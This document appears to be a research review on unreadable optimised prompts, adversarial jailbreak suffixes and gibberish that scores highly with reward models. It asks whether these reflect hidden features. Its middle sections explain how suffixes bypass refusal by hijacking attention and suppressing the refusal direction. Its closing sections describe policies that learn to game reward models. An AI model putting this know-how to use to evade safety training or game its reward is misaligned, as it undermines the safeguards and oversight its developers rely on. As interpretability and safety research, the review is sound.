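This fragility concerns the string rather than any pattern in the data, so it is not a sign of non-robust features. It also depends on a strict test, which counts a damaged string as broken whether it produces a close paraphrase or the sentence about the wrong Russian band. Natural prompts can be sensitive under strict tests too, as Rakotonirina and colleagues showed in their shuffling experiment.

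For Llama 2, successful strings made the target text more probable than did the plain instruction "Repeat this sentence" followed by the text, which is harder to explain by recognisable content alone. For Vicuna, the plain instruction usually worked better. Llama 2 may tend to start with a polite preamble when asked to repeat a sentence, and a search that optimises the probability of the target's first word would avoid that. Cherepanova and Zou suggest instead that the difference comes from Vicuna's extensive training to be helpful.

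### Rare tokens and separate activations

A later study, *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025), examined evil twins for 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters. The researchers also trained a small model with a whole-word vocabulary on children's stories, so that they could read every token in its twins.

A token's influence was measured as the KL divergence between the full prompt and the prompt with that token removed. In most prompts, one token had far more influence than the others. In a twin for the story model, removing the final full stop gave a score of 16.2, while removing the next most influential token gave 2.8. Punctuation was the most common kind of top-ranked token, and nouns were the most common kind overall. The natural prompts also depended on punctuation and nouns, so this does not distinguish the twins from them. Punctuation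 often comes last in a prompt, where it directly affects what the model writes next.

The twins used rarer tokens than natural prompts in both the story model and Pythia-1.4B, the two models whose training data the researchers could check. The researchers suggest that some of these tokens may be under-trained, which would make them a source of model artefacts. A simpler explanation is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores frequency will pick many rare tokens even if it does not need them. The twins' tokens were also spread more evenly, which supports this explanation. On a scale where 1 means that every token is equally common, the Pythia twins scored 0.93 and the natural prompts 0.80.

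Next, the researchers tested whether they could recognise a twin from a model's internal activations. At each layer, they picked the few neurons whose average activity differed most between twins and natural prompts, then trained a simple classifier on those neurons. It separated the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy, but did little better than chance when it had to separate one set of natural prompts from another. (It also did poorly at separating natural prompts from random ones, which is puzzling, because Cherepanova and Zou found that natural, random and optimised prompts formed distinct clusters in Llama 2.)

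Different activations are weak evidence of different features. A classifier could presumably tell French prompts from English ones too, although both can express the same request. To test whether the twins depended more on the neurons that distinguished them from the originals, the researchers switched those neurons off. In most layers this affected the twins and the originals about equally, although the researchers had expected it to harm the twins more. In chat models, the predictions for a twin and its original were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers and became similar again near the end.

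Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) found in *Unnatural language processing* that machine-made and human prompts activated different units and produced different attention patterns even when the outputs were similar. Their preliminary analysis suggests that only natural prompts use a "genuinely linguistic circuit". This could mean that the machine-made strings work through something other than meaning, or that a model processes a jumble of keywords differently from a grammatical sentence even when it gets the same information from both.

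### Scrambled facts and maths problems

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that unreadable strings contain latent features that many models can use, and that this is a general property of language models. The title alludes to work by Ilyas and colleagues on images.

The search looks for a string x from which models can reconstruct a natural text S:

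S′ = the x that maximises Σ over M, Σ over t of log P_M(S | x, t)

Here M is a model, t is a reconstruction task such as "translate this into natural language", and P_M is the probability that M writes S. The researchers used Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and chose swaps that worked well for both together. The search started from the words of S in random order with exclamation marks scattered among them.

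This objective rewards strings that preserve the content of the original text, so unsurprisingly, the models could translate many of them back. For short invented facts, the reconstruction matched the original word for word 56% of the time. More interestingly, the strings also worked for other tasks and in models that were not used in the search.

Duan and colleagues tested this by replacing the background text of a question with its unnatural version and leaving the question itself in plain English. One set of questions was about invented companies and people, so models could not answer from memory. The other set had 100 simple maths problems. The table gives average accuracy over five models that were not part of the search, including GPT-4o.

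| Version of the background text | Invented facts | Simple maths |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Unnatural | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The effect does not seem specific to the two models used in the search. Those models solved 31% of the unnatural maths problems, while Llama 3 70B, which was not used in the search, solved 75%. Llama 3 70B is better at maths in general, but its accuracy also fell by a smaller proportion between the natural and unnatural versions. The ability doesn't seem to depend on chat training either. Versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B without that training solved 38% and 42% of the unnatural problems after seeing eight worked examples in ordinary English.

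To investigate how the models process the strings, Duan and colleagues also deleted each token in turn and measured how much the final-layer representation at the last position changed. For Llama 3 8B, deleting tokens that also occurred in the natural version changed it most, while deleting the added tokens mostly had little effect. They interpret this as the model filtering out noise and extracting keywords.

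The model then seems to infer how the keywords fit together, partly by using the question. As it processed the question, its representation of the unnatural text moved closer to that of the natural text, changing most sharply at the words about the content. When the researchers translated intermediate activations back into tokens, some keywords appeared in a more natural order than in the input. The examples are only partly ordered, so this evidence is only suggestive.

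### The words left in the strings

The filtering analysis supports the objection that these strings aren't a hidden language because they still contain the original words. One natural text in the paper reads "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." The unnatural version contains all twelve of its distinct words and numbers, mixed with code fragments and words from other languages. A patient reader could list them but would struggle to tell which number belongs to which animal.

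Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the result "inevitably contains the tokens that appeared in the original natural string". They also tried a search that began without the original tokens and could not select them. They report that performance was much worse, but give no figures. One would expect this if the visible words carry most of the information. But the restriction also makes the search harder, so a better search might find more strings that work without those words.

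They replied with a keyword experiment, in which they kept the 30%, 50% or 70% of tokens that most influenced the model's prediction and dropped the rest, sometimes adding random tokens to make the text look stranger. Even with 70% of the tokens, four models solved 12% to 28% of the maths problems, compared with 41% to 75% for the unnatural versions.

This comparison is less fair than it looks. In the paper's example, the 70% version of the starfish problem has lost the number 14, so nobody could work out the total number of arms. The unnatural version still contains all four quantities. The low scores therefore show that a maths problem is hard to solve when some of its numbers are missing, but they are weak evidence about whether the remaining words explain the success of the unnatural version.

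The shuffled texts are a better control because they keep all the original words. They account for a large share of the accuracy on invented facts, where a model can often answer by picking out a name or an action, but for less on the maths problems, where it matters which number goes with which noun. In both cases, the search raised accuracy by about 26 or 27 percentage points over the shuffled texts.

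The extra accuracy could still come from ordinary meaning. The search may have put related words closer together, added translations or synonyms, or removed arrangements that suggested the wrong answer. Any of these would make the original easier to reconstruct, which is what the objective rewards. The maths problems also come from a public test set, so some may have been in the models' training data, and the models could have recalled the correct order. Recall alone can't explain the gain, since the same models did much worse on the shuffled versions, but the unnatural versions may have contained better cues for recall.

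### Training on unreadable instructions

If unnatural strings carry usable information, a model should be able to learn from them. Duan and colleagues took LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, and had GPT-4 shorten the instructions so that the search could handle them. They converted each shortened instruction into an unnatural version but left its answer in ordinary English. They then fine-tuned three models on these examples.

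A language model compared replies from models fine-tuned on the unnatural instructions with replies from the same models fine-tuned on the natural ones. The models trained on unnatural instructions won 49.8% of the comparisons for Llama 3 8B, 47.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 52.2% for Llama 3 70B, where 50% would mean that the two were equally good.

The answers were readable, and a model can learn a lot from answers alone, so the result doesn't show that the models learned to follow instructions from gibberish. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that models begin to follow instructions after training on responses without any instructions. The training teaches them what a desirable answer looks like, and they can combine this with what they already know about how questions and answers fit together. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*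 (2024) uses the same design to study how well models can already process instructions before this kind of training.

Duan and colleagues included two controls that address this objection, one with empty instructions and one with random tokens in place of the instructions. The table gives average scores on MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers.

| Instructions used in training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
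|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.557 | 0.605 | 0.760 |
| Unnatural | 0.547 | 0.605 | 0.748 |
| Empty | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.631 |
| Random tokens | 0.499 | 0.526 | 0.627 |

Models trained with no instructions reached 93%, 96% and 83% of the scores of models trained with natural instructions. On the multiple-choice questions alone, Llama 3 8B scored higher with empty instructions (0.579) than with natural ones (0.545). Most of the performance on this test therefore comes from the answers and from what the models had already learned.

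The objection explains only part of the result, since the unnatural instructions evidently contributed something that random tokens did not. The unnatural instructions closed about three quarters of the remaining gap for Llama 3 8B, about 90% of it for Llama 3 70B and all of it for Gemma. Duan and colleagues also report that the two controls did much worse than the unnatural instructions when a language model judged the replies.

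The original words may again explain the effect. A jumbled instruction that contains "aerate" and "soil" still indicates which question the answer belongs to. A control with shuffled instructions would show how much the words contribute on their own, but the researchers used shuffled text only in the question-answering experiment.

This is also why the fine-tuning result is not a text version of the relabelling experiment on images. The visible words fit the answer, whereas the visible content of the images pointed to the wrong label.

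A smaller experiment suggests that models can get better at reading such strings. Duan and colleagues trained four models on unnatural maths problems and tested them on new ones. Accuracy averaged 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after training on natural problems and 14.5% after training with empty ones. The unnatural strings must therefore have something in common that helps with new strings. They may share only a typical kind of clutter, which the models learn to ignore, and scrambled word order, which the models learn to repair.

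### Recovered meaning and hidden features

The strings in these studies easily meet some of the requirements for a non-robust feature. The words "aerate soil" occur in the training data and predict text about soil, and the model probably responds to them for that reason. But people can also see why the words are relevant once they find them among the other tokens. Much of what these experiments found is therefore meaning that people can recover.

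Text can also be hard to read without containing any hidden pattern, for example because it uses abbreviations the reader doesn't know. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) describes BabelTele, a form of text designed for models rather than people. It is full of abbreviations, symbols, names and non-standard expressions, and language models assign it a much lower probability than ordinary text. In early, informal tests, models could still use it to answer questions and recover details.

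Recoverable meaning does not explain every token. Many of the garbled pieces in evil twins affect the output, shuffled words do not account for all of the accuracy on unnatural maths problems, and some strings share few tokens with the sentence they produce. Those effects could come from local word order, loose associations, quirks in the models or predictive patterns that people cannot see. Giving people the unnatural texts, the same questions and enough time to puzzle over them would help narrow this down. If their accuracy improved over the shuffled versions as much as the models' did, there would be little reason to think the search had found a feature invisible to people.

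## How adversarial suffixes act inside chat models

In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient and used it to find suffixes that made safety-trained chat models answer requests they would normally refuse. People could not read the suffixes, and some of them worked on many different requests.

An adversarial suffix is added to a readable request, so it only has to change how the model responds, whereas an unreadable prompt that replaces a readable one has to convey the request itself. Some studies of chat models' internals conclude that the suffix weakens the influence of part of the prompt, while others conclude that it activates ordinary features, such as a style of answering.

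### Attention and the refusal direction

A chat model keeps a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. Attention moves information between tokens. Every layer has several attention heads, and at position i a head adds

Σ over j of A_ij · W x_j

to the activation. Here x_j is the activation of token j, which is either token i itself or an earlier one. W is a learned matrix that determines what the head passes on, and A_ij is the attention weight, the share of the head's attention that token j receives. To get the weights, the head gives each token a score s, computes e^s and divides by the total, so the weights always add up to 1.

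Tokens therefore compete for attention. Suppose a head gives the request a score of 2 and the rest of the prompt a score of 0. The request's share of attention is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. Adding a suffix with a score of 4 cuts that share to about 0.12, although the request's score is still 2. If the request contributes 10 units of "refuse" at full attention and nothing else contributes any, the suffix reduces the head's output from 8.8 units to 1.2 without containing any argument against refusing.

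"Units of refuse" has a fairly precise counterpart in real models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Developers wrap each request in a fixed template, whose last few tokens mark the end of the request and the start of the reply. At those positions, the researchers averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

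r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

They computed one such vector for each layer and template position, then kept the one that best controlled refusal. Projecting an activation onto r measures how strongly the model expresses this "refusal direction".

When Arditi and colleagues erased the direction from the activations, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The direction affects refusal, but Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or might not match any concept with a simple name.

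### One suffix in a small model

The same paper examines a single adversarial suffix in the smallest of the 13 models. The researchers ran 128 harmful instructions through the model three times: unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the refusal direction was strong for the unchanged instructions. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. It stayed strong with random suffixes, so extra gibberish alone does not have this effect.

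Arditi and colleagues then examined the eight attention heads that normally add most to the refusal direction. These heads usually attend to the instruction. With the adversarial suffix in place, they attended to the suffix instead and added much less to the refusal direction, similar to the toy calculation. The researchers measured this shift for only one suffix in one model, and they did not reverse it to see whether refusal came back.

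### Dominance over the last tokens

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov et al., 2025) supplies some of the missing causal evidence. It studies suffixes found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which vary a lot in how many unseen requests they work on.

Experiments with knockout, which blocks attention between chosen tokens, and patching, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another, both suggested that the attack depends on information flowing from the suffix to the last template tokens. The model computes the first word of its reply at the last of these tokens, so whatever dominates them strongly influences how the reply opens. The adversarial suffixes dominated them to an unusual degree, and suppressing this dominance weakened the attack.

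More universal suffixes also tended to be more dominant, with a correlation of 0.55. This correlation is moderate, so something other than dominance must make some suffixes universal.

The suffix cannot completely override the request, however, because a successful suffix gets the model to answer that request. So it must mostly affect whether the model refuses and leave the topic intact. It might do this by controlling the opening words of the reply, while later words draw on the request as usual. In the training data, as elsewhere, replies that open by agreeing normally go on to comply. This pattern is predictive and readable, but it links the opening of a reply to the rest of the reply, not to the suffix.

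### Attention sinks

A few meaningless tokens may attract so much attention because language models in general tend to form attention sinks. Wong, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, describe these as tokens that receive disproportionately high attention although they mean little. The usual example is the marker at the beginning of the input, but other tokens can become sinks too. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that sinks occur in language models of all sizes and emerge during pre-training, before any safety training.

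*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Weakening the influence of these sinks cut attack success by up to 84%, though the typical reduction may be much smaller. The finding held in several models and for several methods of finding suffixes.

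According to the paper, the sink tokens' contribution to the activations lies along the refusal direction and gradually lowers the activations' component in that direction from layer to layer. This claim is stronger than saying that the suffix takes attention away from the request. In the toy case, a suffix that contributed −3 units at full attention would add about −2.6 at its share of 0.87. The total would then fall from 8.8 to about −1.4, compared with 1.2 from the loss of attention alone.

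Models asked to repeat a single word many times sometimes break off and produce unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to attention sinks as well. There is no reason to think the repeated word predicts the unrelated text. If suffixes exploit the same mechanism, their effect also doesn't require a pattern in the data that links them to compliance.

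Attention may matter less for other kinds of string. Subhash and colleagues expected a universal trigger to draw disproportionate attention in a sentiment classifier, but found no conclusive evidence that it did.

### Refusal signals that survive an attack

The explanation suggested so far, that a successful attack removes the model's internal signal to refuse, is probably too simple. Arditi and colleagues cite an earlier study that treats harmfulness and refusal as distinct, and in which suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. A model could therefore still represent a request as harmful but fail to act on it.

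Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B stayed substantially active in the middle layers even when an attack succeeded. They also compared each attention head's contribution to this direction on ordinary harmful requests and on successful attacks. Heads whose contribution fell under attack were concentrated in the early layers, and heads whose contribution rose were mostly in the middle layers.

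Sorting attention heads by whether they rise or fall tends to produce two groups whatever the mechanism, so the interventions are better evidence. Suppressing just eight of the early heads made a model comply with requests it otherwise refused. Removing the middle heads substantially weakened the signal that had survived. Yin and colleagues caution that although suppressing the early heads is sufficient for compliance, real attacks may work in other ways.

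They also traced the effects to individual tokens. The tokens that the attack added suppressed the early heads, but the middle heads responded to them even more strongly than usual.

The researchers pooled several types of attack, some written in fluent English, so these results are not specific to suffixes. Only 2–3% of roughly 10,000 attack samples met their conditions, which left 378 pairs of requests for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. The pooling matters because different attacks may work differently. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch and colleagues (2024) concluded that different methods rely on distinct features that no single direction captures, though they acknowledge that their tools may have been too simple to detect a shared feature.

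### Suffixes that carry an answer style

The findings above concern what a suffix takes away, but in *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked what it might add. Drawing on Ilyas and colleagues' work on images, they conjectured that suffixes represent features that are meaningful to the model.

They began with harmless data. From a standard collection of instructions they sampled 1,000 harmless prompts and had Llama 2 rewrite the answers in a fixed format, either as poems or as point-by-point lists. GPT-4 then removed anything harmful or of poor quality. Next they searched for one suffix e that would make a model F give the formatted answer t_i to every prompt p_i, by minimising

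(1/N) × sum over i of CrossEntropy( F(p_i followed by e), t_i )

Cross-entropy is low when the model gives the desired answer a high probability. The same suffix has to work for all the prompts, so it cannot store the content of any one answer, only the format the answers share.

Each suffix had two versions, one made of real tokens and one made of embeddings that the search could set to any values. Each suffix was added to 500 harmless prompts, and GPT-4 and human raters separately judged whether the answers had the intended format.

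| Suffix | Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B, people | Mistral 7B, GPT-4 | Mistral 7B, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, tokens | 88.4% | 87.2% | 77.0% | 74.2% |
| List, tokens | 87.0% | 86.8% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Poem, embeddings | 96.4% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 92.8% |
| List, embeddings | 98.4% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 98.6% |

The two sets of ratings agree closely. Chat models often write lists unprompted, so some of the lists counted for the list suffixes may have appeared without them. The results for the poem suffixes are more convincing because a chat model rarely answers an everyday question in verse.

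This shows that a suffix can carry a style. To test whether the suffixes that attackers find also do so, Zhao and colleagues repeated the search on pairs of harmful requests and answers, then added the resulting suffixes to harmless prompts. Some produced distinct styles. With one, the model answered a request for tips on staying healthy with a program in BASIC, an old programming language. Another made the model repeat itself. Each of these two styles appeared in 54% to 63% of answers. A token suffix produced bullet points in about 78% of answers, and an embedding suffix produced stories in 29% by GPT-4's count and 24% by the human count.

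These rates describe examples that the researchers picked because they had noticed a style. They admit that not every suffix had an observable style. In a footnote, they add that a suffix without one may contain no feature, or a feature they failed to recognise. Only the second possibility matters for non-robust features, and the experiment cannot distinguish it from the first.

### How much of the prompt is left

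Zhao and colleagues also measured how strongly a suffix shapes the model's state just before it replies. They recorded the last activation for a harmful prompt alone, for the suffix alone and for the two together, then computed the correlation between these activations.

| Suffix | Correlation with prompt alone | Correlation with suffix alone |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty exclamation marks | 0.99 | 0.01 |
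| Attack suffixes made for single prompts | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Poem, embeddings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| List, embeddings | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| BASIC program, embeddings | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Repetition, embeddings | 0.30 | 0.89 |

The suffixes learned from harmful data leave little trace of the prompt, which fits the finding that suffixes dominate the last template tokens. The override account and the features account can both be true, since a suffix could carry a style and gain its influence by capturing attention.

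The correlations are not shares of a whole, though, since the two for the poem suffix add up to 1.49. They also come from the last layer, so they could reflect replies that open in the same way, whatever the mechanism. The same applies to the closeness that Subhash and colleagues found.

### Bugs that induce features

The 2024 workshop paper *Between the Bars* takes a position between these accounts, describing suffixes found by gradient search as "bugs" that induce more general "features". The suffix is unlike anything the model normally processes, but the changes it causes inside the model are understandable.

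*Between the Bars* compares adversarial suffixes with a baseline made by replacing every token in a suffix with its nearest neighbour, which keeps any meaning about the same. The model's highest next-token probability was much lower after the original suffix than after the baseline, and an unsupervised clustering method could separate the two kinds. The paper also reports that suffixes resemble the outputs they induce, and that the researchers could steer a model's behaviour using what they had learned about its activations.

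The position is attractive because it explains why a string can look like noise and still have an orderly effect. But the evidence is preliminary and concerns one family of search methods. The baseline suffixes are gibberish too, so we can learn little from the comparison about how far a suffix is from ordinary text. As with the evil twins, we also can't determine which features the model is using from an unusual activation pattern alone.

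Subhash and colleagues proposed an earlier version of the idea that suffixes resemble their outputs. In their 2023 geometric account, a trigger lies close in meaning to the text it was optimised to produce. Besides the racist trigger for GPT-2, they examined one optimised for claims that the Earth is flat and another for claims against vaccination. Each was close to its target text but also to sentences arguing the opposite, and the model sometimes wrote in favour of vaccination or against a flat Earth.

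This suggests that those two triggers conveyed a topic more than an opinion. Both contain plain words about their topics, so a person could have guessed this. Their meaning is therefore at least partly recoverable, but three triggers are too few to support a general theory.

### From a feature in the model to a pattern in the data

Ilyas and colleagues define features in terms of the data, so for a suffix to count as one, something in it would have to come before compliant answers, or before lists, more often than chance in the text the model learned from. Even if every positive finding here is right, and a suffix does turn down the refusal direction and turn on a list-writing style inside the model, that would not show that it meets this definition.

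The model learned to write lists from real lists and to refuse from examples of refusal, so the internal features behind these behaviors are useful in the ordinary sense. The suffix search uses the model's weights to look for any input that activates those features. It may find a suffix that contains a real cue for a list, such as the word "steps", or it may equally find one whose tokens push the activations the right way through some accident of the weights. Either suffix would activate the same feature and produce lists on new prompts.

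Zhao and colleagues' results show that the effect depends little on the string's history in training text. Their embedding suffixes induced the chosen format more reliably than their token suffixes in every comparison, yet the search could choose embeddings that match no token in the vocabulary and so cannot have occurred in any training text. Such an embedding might still be a blend of tokens that do predict lists, which would support a weaker form of the claim, but nobody has shown that it is.

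The first two premises of the non-robust feature account are that the string contains a pattern from the training data and that this pattern predicts the label there. Both remain untested for suffixes, because none of these studies counted how often parts of a suffix precede the relevant kind of answer in a model's training data. Wallace and colleagues could make the case for "nobody" because they had counts from the dataset. Someone could get counts for suffixes by using a model whose training data are public, as Rakotonirina and colleagues did for pairs of tokens in unreadable prompts.

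The third premise is that the model responds because of such a pattern. Interventions that block or weaken the flow of information from the suffix reduce its effect, so the suffix acts partly through attention. But this would be true whether its tokens gained their influence by predicting something or by becoming sinks. The sink account, if it holds up, favours the second explanation.

The fourth premise requires a pattern that people cannot recognise as relevant and that permitted changes can break. People cannot read most of these suffixes, but they can recognise the features that researchers have identified in them, such as a poem, a bulleted list or a program in BASIC. Zhao and colleagues say that they focused on features people can identify, and that non-robust features which trigger no recognisable style may also exist. Their experiments were not designed to detect such features.

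## Gibberish that reward models and model judges score highly

For a reward model, a predictive pattern is one that is commoner in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and a short calculation shows how much it should be worth. Suppose a pattern occurs in a share p of preferred answers and a share q of rejected ones, independently of each other, and the reward model adds a fixed bonus to any answer that contains it. Ignoring everything else in the answers, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when

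bonus = log[ p(1 − q) / ( q(1 − p) ) ]

With p = 30% and q = 20%, only the preferred answer has the pattern in 24% of pairs, and only the rejected answer has it in 14%. The bonus is the natural logarithm of 0.24/0.14, or about 0.54 points. If the pattern never occurs in the data, p and q are both 0. Every bonus then gives the same loss, so the data do not determine the bonus.

### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

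Zhang and colleagues put a fixed scrambling step between a language model and a reward model. They attacked two open reward models from Skywork, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3. The Llama version had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how well reward models recognise better answers.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model, the attack policy, on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. They replaced each token the policy wrote with another before the reward model scored the text. In one setting, the two models had different vocabularies, and the researchers matched tokens by number, so token 5,000 in the policy's vocabulary became token 5,000 in the reward model's. In the other setting, the models shared a vocabulary, and a fixed random shuffle determined each token's replacement. The policy learned only from the reward model's scores.

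The test used 100 new prompts, with eight attack answers to each. The table gives the average score and the share of answers that beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Answers | Llama model, mean | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen model, mean | Beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0.0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, different vocabularies | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
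| Gibberish, reshuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100.0% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The Llama model scored the reshuffled gibberish an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that gap implies odds of about 260 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

The low scores for random tokens show that neither model rewards text just because it is unfamiliar. On the Llama model, the best and worst of eight random strings for the same prompt differed by only 1.8 points on average, so drawing more of them would almost certainly never produce a score near 40.

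Scrambling alone does not raise the score. Before training, reshuffled answers averaged −18.15 on the Llama model, well below random tokens. After training, with the same reshuffling, the average was 43.78. The reward model therefore scores one kind of gibberish about 62 points higher than another, and the policy learned to produce the higher-scoring kind.

The attack on the Qwen model was less uniform. In the reshuffled setting, 57 of the 800 answers failed to beat GPT-5. Six prompts account for 48 of these failures, with all eight answers failing on each. Success therefore depends partly on the prompt, or on how highly the model scores GPT-5's answer to it.

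### Length, reserved tokens and code fragments

Zhang and colleagues did not check whether the patterns in their strings are more common in preferred answers. They therefore did not test the second premise of the non-robust feature account, though the strings contain some clues.

Each string can be up to 2,048 tokens long, which leaves room for many weak cues. If each cue added 0.54 points, about 30 would cover the 16-point gap between GPT-5's answers and the gibberish in the different-vocabulary setting. A very high score could therefore come from ordinary predictive patterns adding up. But if they simply added up, the score should climb fairly steadily as the string gets longer.

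Zhang and colleagues cut the strings off at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the truncated strings. The shortest had negative average scores, and the averages for longer ones fluctuated but were modestly positive. Every average up to 1,792 tokens was below the GPT-5 mean of 17.48. Between 1,792 and 2,048 tokens, the average jumped from about 7 to above 30.

This looks more like a quirk of the model than an accumulation of useful cues, although length may not be the cause. Training rewarded only complete answers, so it did not push the policy to make the first 1,792 tokens score well without the rest. The decisive tokens could be near the end. Scoring the last 256 tokens alone, or adding 256 tokens of filler to a shorter piece, would help distinguish the effect of length from the effect of those final tokens. The researchers ran the length test in only one of their four combinations of setting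 and reward model.

One published string from the same setting repeats a reserved token many times. Meta keeps such tokens in Llama's vocabulary for later use, so they are probably under-trained, and a high score that depended on them would be an artefact. However, the set-up favoured this token because Qwen's vocabulary is larger than Llama's. The researchers replaced every token ID beyond the end of Llama's vocabulary with the last ID in it, which belongs to a reserved token. This turned thousands of the policy's tokens into the same one.

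The effect does not seem to depend on reserved tokens. The reshuffle left special tokens in place, and the example Zhang and colleagues describe from that setting consists of code identifiers, fragments of several languages and punctuation, much of it repeated. Answers in that setting scored about 10 points higher on average. Under-trained tokens may still contribute, because some rare code identifiers could be under-trained and the attack did not exclude them.

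The strings also differ between the two reward models and between the two settings. If the high scores came from a single hidden feature of good answers, one might expect different searches to converge on it. The variation is only weak evidence that the scores are an artefact, because each scrambling makes different tokens easy for the policy to produce, and strings that look different could share an abstract pattern.

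### Single tokens and readable biases

Code fragments don't raise the score in every reward model. Christian and colleagues searched the smallest of their ten reward models for longer answers with very high or very low scores. For the prompt "What is the best thing ever?", the lowest-scoring answers were runs of code fragments, at −16 to −17. The highest-scoring answers were half readable, with words about love, beauty and friendship. This suggests that code fragments aren't a general sign of a preferred answer, but the comparison is loose because the searches, prompts and models all differ, and code is an especially poor answer to that question.

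The ten models also ranked readable answers differently from one another. Christian and colleagues used them to rank more than 7,000 people, things and ideas from a website where visitors choose which of two items they rank higher. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.55 between pairs of models and 0.29 between the models and the website's visitors. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first.

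Part of this variation seems to come from before preference training. Developers usually build a reward model from a base model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. In the single-token rankings, models ranked close together on the RewardBench leaderboard gave the most similar scores, and sharing a base model made their scores slightly more similar still. The analysis covers only ten models, so the size of the base model's effect is uncertain.

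The effect of word frequency may also come from the base model. More common English words scored higher in all ten models when the question asked for the best thing ever, in eight when it asked for the greatest and in seven when it asked for the worst. Positive words are also more common in English. After Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, the effect was statistically significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Sentiment may therefore explain much of the effect for the question about the best thing.

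Christian and colleagues suspect that the frequency effect carries over to the reward model from the base model, which learns word frequencies to predict text. Common words need not appear more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones. If the researchers are right, the effect is a regularity learned from real text that does not indicate preference, so it fails the second premise. But people might also prefer answers in plain, common words, and the researchers did not have word counts from the preference data to rule this out.

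Some of Christian and colleagues' other findings look more like readable shortcuts. In both of the models they describe in most detail, names of minority groups were among the lowest-scoring tokens, even though the question was about the greatest thing ever. They suggest that these names appear disproportionately often in answers that people rejected as unsafe. If a reward model learned this correlation, it would be relying on a predictive pattern that is easy to break and harmful, but that people can read.

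Formatting may also contribute to high scores. On the smallest model, the single token "LOVE" scored about 4.6 as an answer to the question about the greatest thing, and about 9.0 with bold markers around it. Preferred answers from chat models may well use bold more often than rejected ones.

Zhang and colleagues review earlier work that found that reward models overrate long or flattering answers. A careful reader could mistake such answers for good ones, but would not make that mistake with the gibberish. Length alone cannot explain the gibberish scores, because the random strings were also 2,048 tokens long.

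### A different weakness in each reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, developed Adv-RM, the attack without a scrambling step. It trains a policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly and another scores poorly. The policy's reward for answer y to prompt x is

R₁(x, y) − λ R₂(x, y), provided that R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the second model, and λ sets how much the second score counts. T(x) is the average R₁ score of ordinary answers to the same prompt. An answer with an R₁ score below T(x) earns a lower reward, so the policy cannot succeed just by writing something that both models score low.

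The researchers attacked three reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model scored the adversarial answer above an ordinary one, but people who did not know which method had produced it judged it worse.

| Reward model | Answers that scored highly | Success, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repetitions of the prompt | 100% |
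| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Long texts with gibberish in the middle | 83% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Text without punctuation | 79% |

(People rated 50 answers for each method, so the percentages are approximate.)

All three weaknesses are easy to describe, and none looks like a pattern that should be more common in preferred answers. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly, and those on the two Nemotron models did not transfer between them. By the reasoning used for images, this suggests that the weaknesses are artefacts of the models.

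But the method partly produces this result. Adv-RM rewards answers that a second model scores poorly, much as Nakkiran searched for non-transferring images by keeping ten other classifiers correct. Bukharin and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron as the second model when they attacked the Skywork model and the largest Nemotron model, so the search selected against answers that would transfer to it. The results show that each reward model has some weaknesses of its own, but they don't rule out shared weaknesses.

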